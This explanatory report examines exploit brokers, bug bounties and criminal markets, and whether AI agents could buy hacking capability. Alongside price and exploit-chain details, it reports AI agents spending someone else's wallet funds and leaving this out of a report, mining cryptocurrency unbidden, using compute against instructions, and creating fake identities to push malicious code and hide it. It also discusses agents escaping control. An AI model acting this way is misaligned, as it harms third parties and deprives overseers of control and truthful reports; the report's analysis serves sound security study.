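# Exploit brokers, bug bounty platforms and criminal markets as a source of hacking capability for AI agents

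## How hacking capability is bought and sold

Hacking capability is whatever lets someone into a computer system against its owner's wishes. It can be knowledge of a flaw, code that exploits the flaw, a stolen login, or a service that bundles these. All of these are bought and sold. Intelligence agencies and police forces buy from specialist firms, software makers pay to hear about flaws in their own products, and criminals buy from one another on forums. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act online by sending messages, running code or making payments. In principle, one could try to buy in any of these markets. Its chances of success would depend a good deal on what it wanted and who sold it, because the sellers offer different kinds of goods and earn their money in different ways.

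### The goods

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone could use to make a system do what its owner has not allowed. An exploit is the code or technique that does so. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes a lot of work. For example, someone who notices that a phone's video player crashes on a malformed file must still build a file that quietly takes over the phone. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) distinguishes four goods, each with its own price: the defect, the exploit primitive (a single useful ability that the defect gives an attacker, such as writing to a chosen place in memory), the exploit chain, and access to the target itself. Ellis attributes most of the confusion about this market to people treating the four as one.

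Modern phones and browsers run risky code, such as the code that displays web pages, inside a sandbox, a walled-off area with few permissions. An attacker who breaks the web-page code therefore gains little access, and needs a second exploit to get out of the sandbox and often a third to control the operating system. This sequence is called an exploit chain. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a yearly review from Google's threat intelligence group, describes a chain that attackers used on Android phones. It combined flaws in the part of Chrome that displays web pages, a software library for the phone's graphics chip, and the driver for that chip. Several of the chains discovered in 2025 used three or more flaws.

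A reliable exploit chain costs far more than a single bug, partly because somebody has to find every link, and partly because the chain fails if any link fails. If three exploits each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the chain works about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). For the chain to work 95% of the time, each exploit has to work more than 98% of the time. Buyers care about reliability because a failed attempt may crash the phone and alert its owner. A patch for any one link also breaks the chain until the seller finds a replacement.

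When Apple announced the bounty rates that took effect in November 2025, it estimated that the exploit chains behind commercial spyware cost millions of dollars to develop. Apple pays researchers more for completing more of a chain. A researcher who takes over the web-page code in Apple's browser engine and escapes the sandbox can earn up to $300,000. One who goes on to make the phone run any code with any permissions can earn up to $1 million. Components that a researcher cannot link together earn proportionally less.

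A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, or an exploit for such a flaw, so even a fully updated system may be vulnerable. Charrier and colleagues use a narrower definition, counting only flaws that attackers used before a patch was public. They found 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Such counts exclude exploits that governments hold but have not used. Once a flaw becomes public, it is called an n-day. It still works against any system that has not been updated, and many systems can go without updates for a long time. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) points out that if the maker never patches a version, the n-day serves the same purpose as the original zero-day, at a higher risk to whoever uses it.

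Much of a zero-day's value comes from how few people know about it. Another edition of *What Is a Bug Worth?* lists six factors that set an exploit's value: upkeep costs, decay over time, the risk of detection, available substitutes, the buyer's ability to turn it into access, and the rate at which others rediscover the flaw. AI has raised that rate. D'Antoine, who runs the security firm Margin Research, calls a zero-day a "half-day" if AI models search the affected software so heavily that the flaw probably won't stay secret for long. For a short while, a half-day is worth as much as any other zero-day.

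Buyers generally have to pay for an exploit before they can inspect it, because a description detailed enough to judge it may also let them recreate it. Paying in instalments can reduce the buyer's risk. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI agents compiled and which gets some dates wrong, draws on leaked emails from the Italian spyware maker Hacking Team. In 2013 the company bought an Adobe Flash Player exploit for $45,000, with half due upfront and the rest in two monthly instalments. Such terms let a buyer stop paying if the flaw is patched before all the instalments are due. Criminal forums offer similar protection through escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until both sides have met agreed conditions.

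### Exploit brokers and their price lists

An exploit broker buys exploits from the researchers who write them and resells them, usually to governments. The researcher hands over working code and, for the best prices, a promise to tell nobody else. The customer gets a period of covert access that lasts until someone finds and fixes the flaw. In between, as the news site ForkLog describes the trade, the broker refines its purchase into a finished product. Jacob Wohl, who runs a would-be broker called IRIS C2, gave Krebs on Security (2026) a similar account: researchers often bring in a promising idea that does not yet work dependably, and the firm makes it stable. (Wohl is a convicted felon with no formal training in computing, so the agreement with ForkLog is worth more than the testimony.)

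Brokers sell mostly to intelligence and military agencies and to commercial surveillance vendors, which build spyware around exploits and sell it to governments. In 2025, Charrier and colleagues traced more zero-days to these vendors than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began counting. A broker earns either a markup or a commission. *Confirmed Historical Prices* puts the commission at about 15 to 17%, based on statements from several people in the business.

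Some brokers publish the prices they offer researchers. Crowdfense, a firm in the United Arab Emirates, announced a $30 million programme to buy exploits in 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, it offered between $10,000 and $9 million per submission. The top price was for a chain of phone exploits that arrives by text message and is "zero-click", meaning that the victim does not have to do anything. Crowdfense would consider only fully working exploits, and priced partial chains in proportion. Five years earlier, Security Affairs noted, its best offer for a zero-click phone exploit was $3 million.

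*Edge Under Siege*, a study by TrendAI, the business arm of the security company Trend Micro, gives Crowdfense's price list as of early 2026 and the last known offers from Zerodium, an American broker that pioneered the public price chart.

| Target | Crowdfense, early 2026 | Zerodium, last known |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million | $2 million |
| Android phone, zero-click chain | $5 million | $2.5 million |
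| Windows, zero-click | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Word or Excel, running the attacker's code | $500,000 | – |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment, running the attacker's code | $100,000 | – |
| Windows or Linux, raising a user's privileges | $100,000 | – |
| Home router (D-Link, TP-Link, Netgear), running the attacker's code | $50,000 | – |

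The Russian broker Operation Zero, which the United States sanctioned in February 2026, offered even more in 2023, up to $20 million for full exploit chains against iPhones and Android phones. In March 2025, SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero was offering up to $4 million for exploits against the messaging app Telegram. The same article reported that Zerodium appeared to have shut down. Zerodium had deleted its social media posts and reduced its website to a single page with an encryption key, and its founder did not reply to questions.

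All of these figures are what brokers offer researchers, not what they charge customers. Crowdfense quotes customers privately for an iPhone chain. The price may be higher than the researcher's fee, to cover the broker's work and profit, or lower, if the broker can sell the same exploit several times. The table therefore doesn't show whether an agent with $100,000 could afford a Windows privilege exploit.

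The offers also don't show what researchers actually receive. Peter Williams, who worked for an American company, stole eight zero-day exploits and sold them to Operation Zero between 2022 and 2025 for about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, according to Cybersecurity Help's *US sanctions Russian cyber broker Operation Zero*. That is about $160,000 each, but the figure is only loosely comparable to the $20 million offer. A thief is in a poor position to bargain, and although MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* describes the eight as proprietary tools built for US government use, none of them was necessarily a complete phone chain.

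The Hacking Team emails, which show a customer's side, also record a final price well below the opening one. A Windows privilege exploit first priced at $150,000 sold for $95,000 in 2014. Advertising a payout also costs nothing. IRIS C2 advertises payouts of up to $7 million, but Krebs on Security found that the company, though registered as a federal contractor, had no apparent direct government contracts.

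### Bounty platforms, forums and criminal services

Bug bounty platforms run programmes in which organisations pay researchers to find flaws in the organisations' own systems so that they can be fixed. Researchers submit a report, often with a demonstration that the flaw is real. The platform earns its income from fees paid by the organisations. *Bug Bounty Program* (2025), a price list for British public bodies, starts at £25,000 a year for a basic licence and goes up to £380,000 for a licence that includes triage (sorting good reports from bad) for up to 5,000 reports.

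The bug bounty platform HackerOne paid researchers 26% more in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, though its CEO, Kara Sprague, expects routine flaws, which automated tools now find easily, to earn researchers less in future (interview in Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*).

Large software makers often run their own bug bounty programmes. Between 2020 and the announcement of its new rates, Apple paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers, or roughly $44,000 each on average. In August 2026 it limited submissions after a flood of poor AI-written reports (MacRumors, *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop*, 2026), but kept its top reward at $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses.

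Like a broker, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative buys flaws in other companies' products, but it then reports them to the makers. TrendAI, which runs the Initiative, calculates that brokers offer 20 to 40 times as much for a phone exploit chain as the Initiative's hacking contests award. TrendAI has an interest in this comparison, but it is plausible that brokers pay extra for a flaw that stays secret and usable.

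Criminal forums work more like classified advertisements pages, where individuals sell exploits for whatever a buyer will pay, sometimes charging more for exclusive rights. The buyers are mainly other criminals. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports the results of a study by BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, of exploit adverts from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the adverts. The website software WordPress accounted for 15%, nearly all of it for add-ons from other developers. About a third of the exploits would let an attacker run code on a remote machine, and 27% would raise the privileges of an attacker who already has access.

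Most of these look like single steps, whereas the brokers' highest offers are for whole chains. Some deals closed in under six hours. Asking prices vary widely. In May 2026, Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) recorded one of $80,000, for an exploit against the website software Joomla. An advert is weak evidence that the exploit exists. A quarter of the sellers in BI.ZONE's sample claimed that their exploits worked on current versions, with no independent confirmation. Charrier and colleagues, who count real attacks, linked only nine of 2025's zero-days to groups seeking money.

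An initial access broker sells a working way into a particular organisation's network, such as a password for its remote-access system or a hidden program already running on one of its servers. The usual buyers are ransomware crews, who then don't have to break in themselves. Brokers charge per network. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2025* reports booming sales of such access to Russian organisations. Access brokers also buy exploits, and *What Is a Bug Worth?* lists them as one of seven kinds of exploit buyer. TrendAI mentions campaigns in which one exploit for a piece of network equipment gave attackers access to hundreds of victims' networks, and a broker could sell access to each of those separately.

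Ransomware is software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that the attacker can demand payment. In ransomware-as-a-service, operators supply it to outside attackers, called affiliates, for a fee or a share of the ransom. According to the SANS Institute, affiliates get the malicious program, hidden servers on the anonymity network Tor, and a portal for negotiating with victims. SANS gives Qilin as an example. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Qilin was the most active such programme in the world in November, with at least 365 claimed victims in three months.

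Under Qilin's 2023 terms, an affiliate kept 80% of a ransom of $3 million or less and up to 85% of a larger one, so a $1 million ransom brought the operators $200,000. The ransom went to the affiliate's wallet, and the affiliate then passed on the operators' share. This arrangement makes the choice of customer matter much more to the operators than to someone who sells an exploit once, for cash.

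Developers and resellers also sell access to general-purpose AI models, charging by subscription or by use. These models may be able to find flaws, write exploits or repair exploits that do not work. Nearly all the buyers are ordinary people and businesses, and many are defenders. Apple's iOS 26.6 update fixed almost 90 flaws, and Apple credited Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security with finding some of them. Attackers use the same kinds of product. After files from a hacker's workstation leaked in 2025, TrendAI examined the browsing history and found AI services for translating code between programming languages, reviewing code and general chat. TrendAI judged the hacker more likely to be aligned with China than with North Korea, the original suspect.

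### Three kinds of non-human buyer

A non-human buyer is an AI agent that decides on a purchase and makes it itself, such as buying an exploit for a particular company's firewall. The agent may be acting on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, which may or may not want the purchase.

The agent might be working for a criminal who has told it to break into the company and allowed it to spend money doing so. It might instead work for an honest security firm that the company has hired to test its defences. The firm gave the agent a budget for cloud servers and software, but the agent finds the firewall hard to beat and spends part of the budget on a criminal forum. The firm did not authorise this and would not have done so if asked. Or the agent might have no principal, because it has escaped its operator's control or its operator has abandoned it, and it pays for its own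 computing with money it has earned or stolen.

The same barrier can hinder one of these agents and not another. Buyer vetting, for example, is a seller's checks on who a customer is and what the customer will do with the goods. If a seller insists on a passport and a video call, the criminal can appear in person or send a straw buyer, a person or company that buys in its own name for someone who stays hidden. Sanctioned businesses already use companies in a similar way. Cybersecurity Help reported that Operation Zero's owner set up a firm in the United Arab Emirates, allegedly in part to get round American sanctions on Russian banks.

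The security firm's agent may not need to trick the seller, because the firm is real, its registration and bank account are in order, and it has a respectable reason to want exploits. A seller could verify all of this without discovering that no person at the firm decided to buy. The agent without a principal would find buying hardest. It has no documents of its own, so it must forge or steal some, or recruit a straw buyer.

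Controls on the principal's side, by contrast, can stop the security firm's agent but not the criminal's. A spending limit, or a rule that a manager must approve each payment to a new supplier, could stop the firm's agent before it contacts a seller. A seller could get some of the same protection by looking up the firm's phone number independently and calling to ask whether anyone there had placed the order. Neither measure works against the criminal's agent, because the criminal will approve the payment and answer the phone. The approval rule does not apply to an agent with no principal, since it has no manager, but the phone check may well expose it because there is nobody to take the call.

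Punishment also differs. Police can arrest the criminal if they can find them. The security firm could lose money and its reputation, so it has a reason to supervise its agents before anything goes wrong. If an agent has no principal, there is no one to threaten with prison, and the authorities would have to go after the things the agent depends on, such as its funds, accounts and servers.

An agent can also end up with nobody directing it in the middle of a deal. The firm that runs it might go bankrupt, or lose track of the agent while its company card still works. To a seller, the agent still looks like an ordinary corporate customer.

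## Three views of AI agents as buyers

Most arguments about AI agents as buyers come from writing on related subjects, such as cryptocurrency, the price of exploits or the ethics of selling them. Some writers expect agents to buy what they need and doubt that anyone could stop them. Others think purchases will hardly matter because AI is making exploits so cheap to write. Exploit brokers say they choose their customers carefully. If they do, that should keep most agents out.

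### Agents will buy, and nobody will stop them

Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen logins, illustrates this view in *The Autonomous Adversary* (2026) with a hypothetical agent that has internet access and one instruction, to maximise resources. The agent first collects or buys infostealer logs, which are files of passwords and login cookies that malware has copied from people's computers. A login cookie shows a website that someone has already signed in, so the agent can use one to open a company's email without a password or security code. It searches the messages for more passwords and keys, installs ransomware, and negotiates a ransom in bitcoin. It then spends the bitcoin on zero-days and more computing power.

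Such an agent could have a large budget. Hudson Rock says that stolen logins for Change Healthcare, which it found in its own database, led to a $22 million ransomware attack. People carried out that attack, but a single ransom of that size would give an agent more than Operation Zero's highest offer for a phone exploit chain. Hudson Rock gives no example of an agent completing the whole cycle, though it points to Molt Road, a new website it describes as a black market for agents.

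The story gives the agent a motive and a budget, but it doesn't explain why a seller would deal with such a customer or why nobody would freeze the money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) answers both questions. The paper begins by observing that money makes almost any goal easier to reach, so an agent may come to seek it without being asked. The agent's developers may have given it a cryptocurrency wallet, and if they haven't, it might learn to set one up using freely available software.

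Ordinary money passes through banks, which have to identify their customers and can halt or reverse a payment. An agent needs only a pair of cryptographic keys to pay in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the payment once the network has recorded it. The public record shows the sender's and recipient's addresses, which are strings of characters, so a seller can't tell from the payment whether a person sent it.

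Criminals have good reason to distrust one another, and they can't sue when a deal goes wrong. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and pay out cryptocurrency, removes part of this problem. The seller can see that the money is there, and the buyer can't withhold it once the seller has met the contract's conditions. Marino and Juels expect this guarantee to attract suppliers, including hitmen, bribable politicians and vendors of zero-day exploits. Honest suppliers of computing might also serve an agent without realising what it was.

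The last premise, that nobody may be able to stop the agent afterwards, comes from *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from IC3, an academic consortium that studies cryptocurrencies. Allen and colleagues call agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". Somebody might build one to persist, or an ordinary agent might escape its restricted environment and copy itself. They think such agents would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves whatever their original purpose. They also point out that cryptocurrency law relies on identifying an operator, and that it is unclear whom the authorities would pursue if no person directs the agent.

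On these premises, an agent has a reason to want exploits, can pay for them without permission, can deal with sellers who have no reason to trust it, and has little to fear from the police. Some agents will therefore buy exploits. This would take only a few misbehaving agents and a few careless sellers.

These two academic works are not independent warnings, because Juels co-wrote one and co-edited the other. Allen and colleagues report that models could not yet copy themselves onto outside computers unaided. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026), the IC3 researchers reject the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The wallet lets the agent pay without asking each time, but the agent still depends on people and on the machines it runs on. Whoever controls those machines can switch them off, however much bitcoin the agent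 has. Marino and Juels concede that exchanges can identify customers who convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, that investigators can sometimes trace payments through the public record, and that making agents safe may be tractable.

### Buying will hardly matter

Security researcher Mathias Payer (2026) predicts in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* that AI agents will "destroy the market for exploits" by making exploits a cheap commodity. He reasons that exploits used to require a lot of skilled manual work, and that a person can now hand nearly all of that work to a model.

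Payer describes a sequence of four agents. The first reads the source code file by file and lists possible flaws, many of them mistaken. The second works out whether an attacker could make the program reach each suspicious piece of code. The third tries inputs until the program crashes, and the fourth turns the crash into an exploit that gets past the program's defences. The agents can test their ideas by running the program, so they can discard false leads and improve a nearly working exploit by trial and error. Payer thinks this makes many existing defences useless, because they mostly worked by making attacks tedious.

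Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, made a similar forecast, also in April 2026. He expected that much of the important vulnerability research would soon consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking it for zero-days.

Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, had already tested whether AI agents could turn a flaw into an exploit. He gave agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a zero-day flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. He set six scenarios with different defences and different goals, such as opening a command line or connecting back to the attacker's server. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Both models are now about a year old.

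Two companies that sell AI security products have since published costs. Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) reports a test of GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download and run, on hundreds of known flaws in browsers and operating systems. The model was given only the maker's advisory and patch for each flaw. It produced at least a repeatable crash for more than 200 of them, and the median cost of a working exploit was $25.42. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* covers a previously unknown flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. None of the generally available models Xint tried in May could find the flaw. Finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September.

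Anyday Security's model had the patch to work from, and Xint measured only the cost of finding a flaw, so neither figure is the price of a new exploit chain. Still, the figures show why someone might expect agents to stop buying exploits. An agent has a reason to buy only if the seller's price, plus the trouble and risk of dealing with the seller, is less than the cost of building the same thing. On a criminal forum, the seller may be a fraud or a police officer, so even a free exploit may not be worth the risk to an agent that can write its own for $25.

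If Payer is right, agents will leave the market because they already have the hacking capability it sells, which is no comfort to defenders. He thinks AI agents favour attackers for now, though he hopes the large number of accurate bug reports will eventually lead to better software.

D'Antoine agrees with much of this. She notes that AI companies now employ many of the best offensive researchers and train models on their expertise, and she expects those models to concentrate on the most popular software. Some customers may come to believe they can produce all the exploits they need. But she disagrees with Payer about what happens next. She thinks it would be foolish to treat even a short-lived "half-day" as worthless, and she expects a volatile market, with gluts and shortages that depend on the target, the type of exploit and the quality of the open models available at the time.

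She also raises the possibility that an exploit loses value because of the tools used to find it. If a hostile company runs the AI model used to find a flaw, that company may know about the flaw too. A customer worried about this might pay extra for an exploit that a person found by hand. For the same reason, an agent might buy an exploit that it could have built itself.

Ondrej Vlcek goes further in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, denying that finding flaws has become a commodity. He writes for AISLE, which sells AI that finds and fixes flaws. He accepts that some kinds of discovery have become cheap, but asks why brokers would pay up to $9 million for a zero-click phone chain, and $3 million for exploits against Chrome and Safari, if anyone could produce them for pennies. The question is fair, but Crowdfense was already offering that much in 2024, so the figure may reflect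 the market before the latest models. It is also only an advertised offer.

Payer's forecast is about prices and doesn't by itself show that agents won't buy. People buy cheap commodities all the time, often because making their own would be a nuisance. The forecast also covers only exploits. Hudson Rock's hypothetical agent starts with stolen logins, and a model can't work out a stranger's password by reading source code.

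### Sellers can keep such buyers out

Brokers describe their trade as closed to unvetted buyers. In a press release from some years ago, Crowdfense said that it served a "carefully selected group" of institutional customers and wanted only exploits that would help government agencies lawfully obtain information from specific targets. In a 2026 announcement by its partner NDAY Security, the company still described its clients as vetted institutions. Netragard, another broker, calls brokers irresponsible if they don't thoroughly vet their customers. Desired Effect (2025), a marketplace that sells researchers' exploits to defenders, also promises that its buyers are vetted.

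Such rules would keep out AI agents as a by-product. A broker that sells to a few dozen government agencies, through officials it has met, can exclude AI agents by turning away strangers, without having to detect them. An agent would struggle to impersonate a defence ministry, even though it can forge a passport or register a company.

Brokers also have selfish reasons to be choosy about customers. If a customer uses an exploit against hundreds of targets at once, somebody will probably notice and the maker will patch the flaw, so the broker can't sell the exploit to anyone else. A broker whose exploit was used in a ransomware attack might also lose its government customers. If the best exploit chains are available only from sellers with these incentives, an agent must rely on what criminals advertise on forums, which is mostly single steps with little proof that they work.

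Companies that handle the money can also intervene, so sellers would not have to do all the work. Many payments by agents use stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows that of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issue the main ones, can freeze coins and do so to enforce sanctions. Marino and Juels suggest that companies handling payments could demand proof of human approval, perhaps a fingerprint or face scan, before allowing an unusual payment. They also propose spending limits and wallets that need several parties to sign each payment.

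Most of the evidence so far that sellers are careful comes from their own writing, often press releases. Netragard insists on vetting before a sale but considers what customers do with an exploit afterwards to be "none of our business". A broker with that view might approve a respectable firm and never learn that the firm had since handed its purchasing to an AI agent.

Competition also makes vetting less reliable, because a broker that refuses a doubtful customer may lose the sale to a less scrupulous rival. This is a reason for shared standards or state rules, which governments are discussing in the Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative on commercial hacking tools. Such rules would have to cover more than brokers. DSIT's *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), research for Britain's technology ministry, describes a sector that includes legal security testers, the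 developers who supply them, and groups that hack for clients, usually without the target's consent. Criminals would ignore any rules, so anyone relying on vetting has to assume either that criminals sell little worth having or that they have their own reasons to avoid unknown customers.

### Where the views part

Each view could be right about part of the market. Brokers might turn away an agent that a forum seller would serve, while another agent might write its own exploits and contact neither. Answers to five questions would help to establish how much of the market each view describes.

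- Can an agent complete a purchase without a person's help? Hudson Rock takes it for granted. A wallet deals with payment, but the agent must also find a seller, get past any checks and receive goods that work.

- Would an agent want to buy? Payer's argument is strongest where an agent can read the source code and test its attempts. It is weaker where the agent is short of time, cannot get a copy of the target to practise on, or needs a stolen login.

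- Do sellers know who their buyers are? Even a broker that has correctly identified a company may not know whether a person there decided to buy.

- Does escrow help unknown buyers or stop them? Marino and Juels expect automatic payment to make strangers willing to trade. A smart contract, however, can only pay correctly if it can establish that the seller has delivered, which is harder for an exploit than for a sum of money. A person who holds the payment could test the goods, but could also refuse to serve the buyer.

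- Whom can the law reach? Allen and colleagues doubt that rules aimed at operators would work against an agent that nobody directs. The seller and the companies that the agent depends on may still be within reach, depending on which country they are in and whether anyone can identify them.

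## Whether an agent can complete a purchase without a person

As of December 2026, no verified public case exists of an AI agent buying an exploit on its own. An agent needs money, an identity that the seller will accept, enough judgement to avoid fraud, and a way to pay, and most of the evidence concerns these requirements separately. Researchers have tested some of them in small shops and simulated markets, while the best evidence on the others comes from accidents.

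### Money

The easiest way for an agent to get money is from its principal. If the principal provides none, the agent must earn money, steal it or operate without it.

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run its code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Running code there costs a small fee in test tokens. OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend tokens. The model tried to get free tokens from developer services, and when that failed, it found someone else's wallet and used it to pay the fees.

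The tokens had little real-world value. In its logs, the model considered whether it had permission to use them and decided that spending them was acceptable, partly because they had no cash value. It finished the task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending 13 weeks later, on 25 September, while auditing earlier runs. It concluded that the model should have had the owner's consent rather than relying on its own estimate of the harm.

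The model's excuse would not apply to a real purchase, because Sepolia tokens are for testing and an exploit costs real money. The same model might well have refused to take $80,000 from somebody's savings. The omission from the report is more worrying. If a security firm's agent spent part of its budget on a criminal forum and left the purchase out of its report, the firm would learn about it only by checking its payment records.

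ROME, an experimental agent from a research lab associated with Alibaba, seemed to go after money more directly. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that describes its training, the researchers first learned of the problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. The agent had diverted some of the servers' graphics chips to mining cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, though nobody had asked it to and its tasks didn't require it.

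Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* attributes this to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and not to a conscious decision. It is unclear what prompted the mining, though ROME may have picked up the idea from examples in its training data. The article mentions no income from the mining. The case shows that an agent can start a money-making activity without being told to, but it only weakly supports Marino and Juels's prediction that agents will seek money to spend on something else.

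Other agents have taken what they needed without paying. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* describes a test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 ran out of the credits it needed to keep using an AI service. It found free computing power online, although it recognised that this broke its instructions, and passed the test. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a criminal agent that hijacks other people's AI models and is designed to run an entire cyberattack without human help. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes what appears to be the same agent recruiting others to mine cryptocurrency.

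None of these agents bought anything. Money helps an agent only if the agent has no easier way to get what it needs, and so far the agents that ran short have found other ways.

### An identity the seller will accept

Identity checks vary widely. A forum seller may deal with a buyer known only by a username, while a bank or cryptocurrency exchange asks for proof that its customer is a real, identifiable person.

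The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how well agents cope with such obstacles. Its RepliBench tests cover the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet, including passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

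Models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. A buyer needs only the early steps, so these results weaken the case that agents can't buy.

The 60% figure is an average over very different tasks, so it doesn't measure how often a model passed an identity check. Black and colleagues, whom Allen and colleagues cite, found that models could do many parts of self-replication but struggled with identity verification in particular. AISI also warns that its tasks are simpler than the real ones, and that success in them does not guarantee success in the real world. But the models tested are well over a year old, and newer ones are much more capable.

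A purchase takes several steps, and failing at any one of them can end it. If an agent had to get through four steps and succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete about 13% of its attempts (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). But an agent can try again, and with ten independent attempts its chance of at least one success would be about 75%. A seller's checks are therefore much more useful if the agent loses something when an attempt fails, such as a deposit or an account that took months to build up.

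In July 2026, two agents set up identities on the real internet without being instructed to, during an AISI test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside companies that provide internet services. Such accounts often require little more than an email address, so the episode is only weak evidence that a model could pass as a bank customer.

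According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the other agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

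AISI had left internet access open and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also made the challenge appear impossible to the agent within the rules. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The conditions were unusual, but the agent was trying to win a stranger's trust, which an unknown buyer also has to do.

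The code looked wrong, so the maintainer did not need to work out that the identities belonged to an AI agent. An exploit seller receives only money and therefore has no such clue.

One agent in the same test also left messages offering to cooperate with others and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An account can therefore outlast the agent that made it, so a seller who trusts an account because of its long history may be dealing with a different agent from the one that built that history.

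An agent that can't pass a check might pay a person to do it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems that acquire, manage and spend resources, cites a website called RentAHuman. There is little evidence that agents can use such help to buy exploits, and no documented case of one doing so. The closest example in AISI's account is the Mythos 5 agent, which tried to deceive real people by sending them messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment built for handling such files.

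Hiring someone also adds another purchase before the main one, because the agent must find a person, judge whether to trust them, and pay them. The helper could keep the money, keep the exploit or go to the police. An agent could reduce the last risk by not telling the helper what the job was for, but a person whose own name is on an exploit purchase has good reason to ask. Hiring helps most when the person's task is small and looks innocent, such as registering a company that the agent could then use as a straw buyer with a broker.

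### Telling good sellers from bad ones

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop selling real goods in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic's page on the first phase says Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When employees asked for a Dutch speciality, Claudius quickly found two companies that sold it.

Claudius was much worse at dealing with people. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. After this phase, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that better models and tools made the shop profitable in the second phase, but that people could still manipulate it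 and it still ran into legal problems.

A buyer of exploits also has to find adverts and refuse bad deals from people who want to cheat. Finding adverts is easier, and Claudius could already do something like it in 2025. Anthropic's employees were trying to cheat Claudius for fun, and a criminal with $80,000 at stake would probably try harder.

In a later trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings on the office messaging system. Claude first asked each employee what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The system then picked agents at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading began, nobody could intervene, and the agents agreed to deals without checking with the employees they represented. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and employees exchanged goods based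 on the results of only one.

ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* describes a test in which 69 employees had $100 each. Their agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listings, worth over $4,000 in total, or about $22 a deal. Participants were broadly satisfied, and some were willing to pay for such a service.

Project Deal is good evidence that an agent can negotiate and agree to a purchase unaided. It is much weaker evidence about buying from criminals, because the sellers were all known colleagues, and anyone who handed over a faulty item would still have had to see the buyer at work. People also delivered the goods. An exploit would be easier to deliver, since an agent can receive it as a file, but harder to check.

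*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which some agents represented customers and others businesses. It used invented data about Mexican restaurants and building contractors. An agent could search for businesses, send messages, propose an order, pay, and fetch new messages. The customers' agents didn't know in advance which businesses could meet a request or at what price, so they had to ask.

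The best models got customers close to the best possible outcome, but only when the search tool returned ideal results. They did much worse as the market grew. All of them also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as offering better quality.

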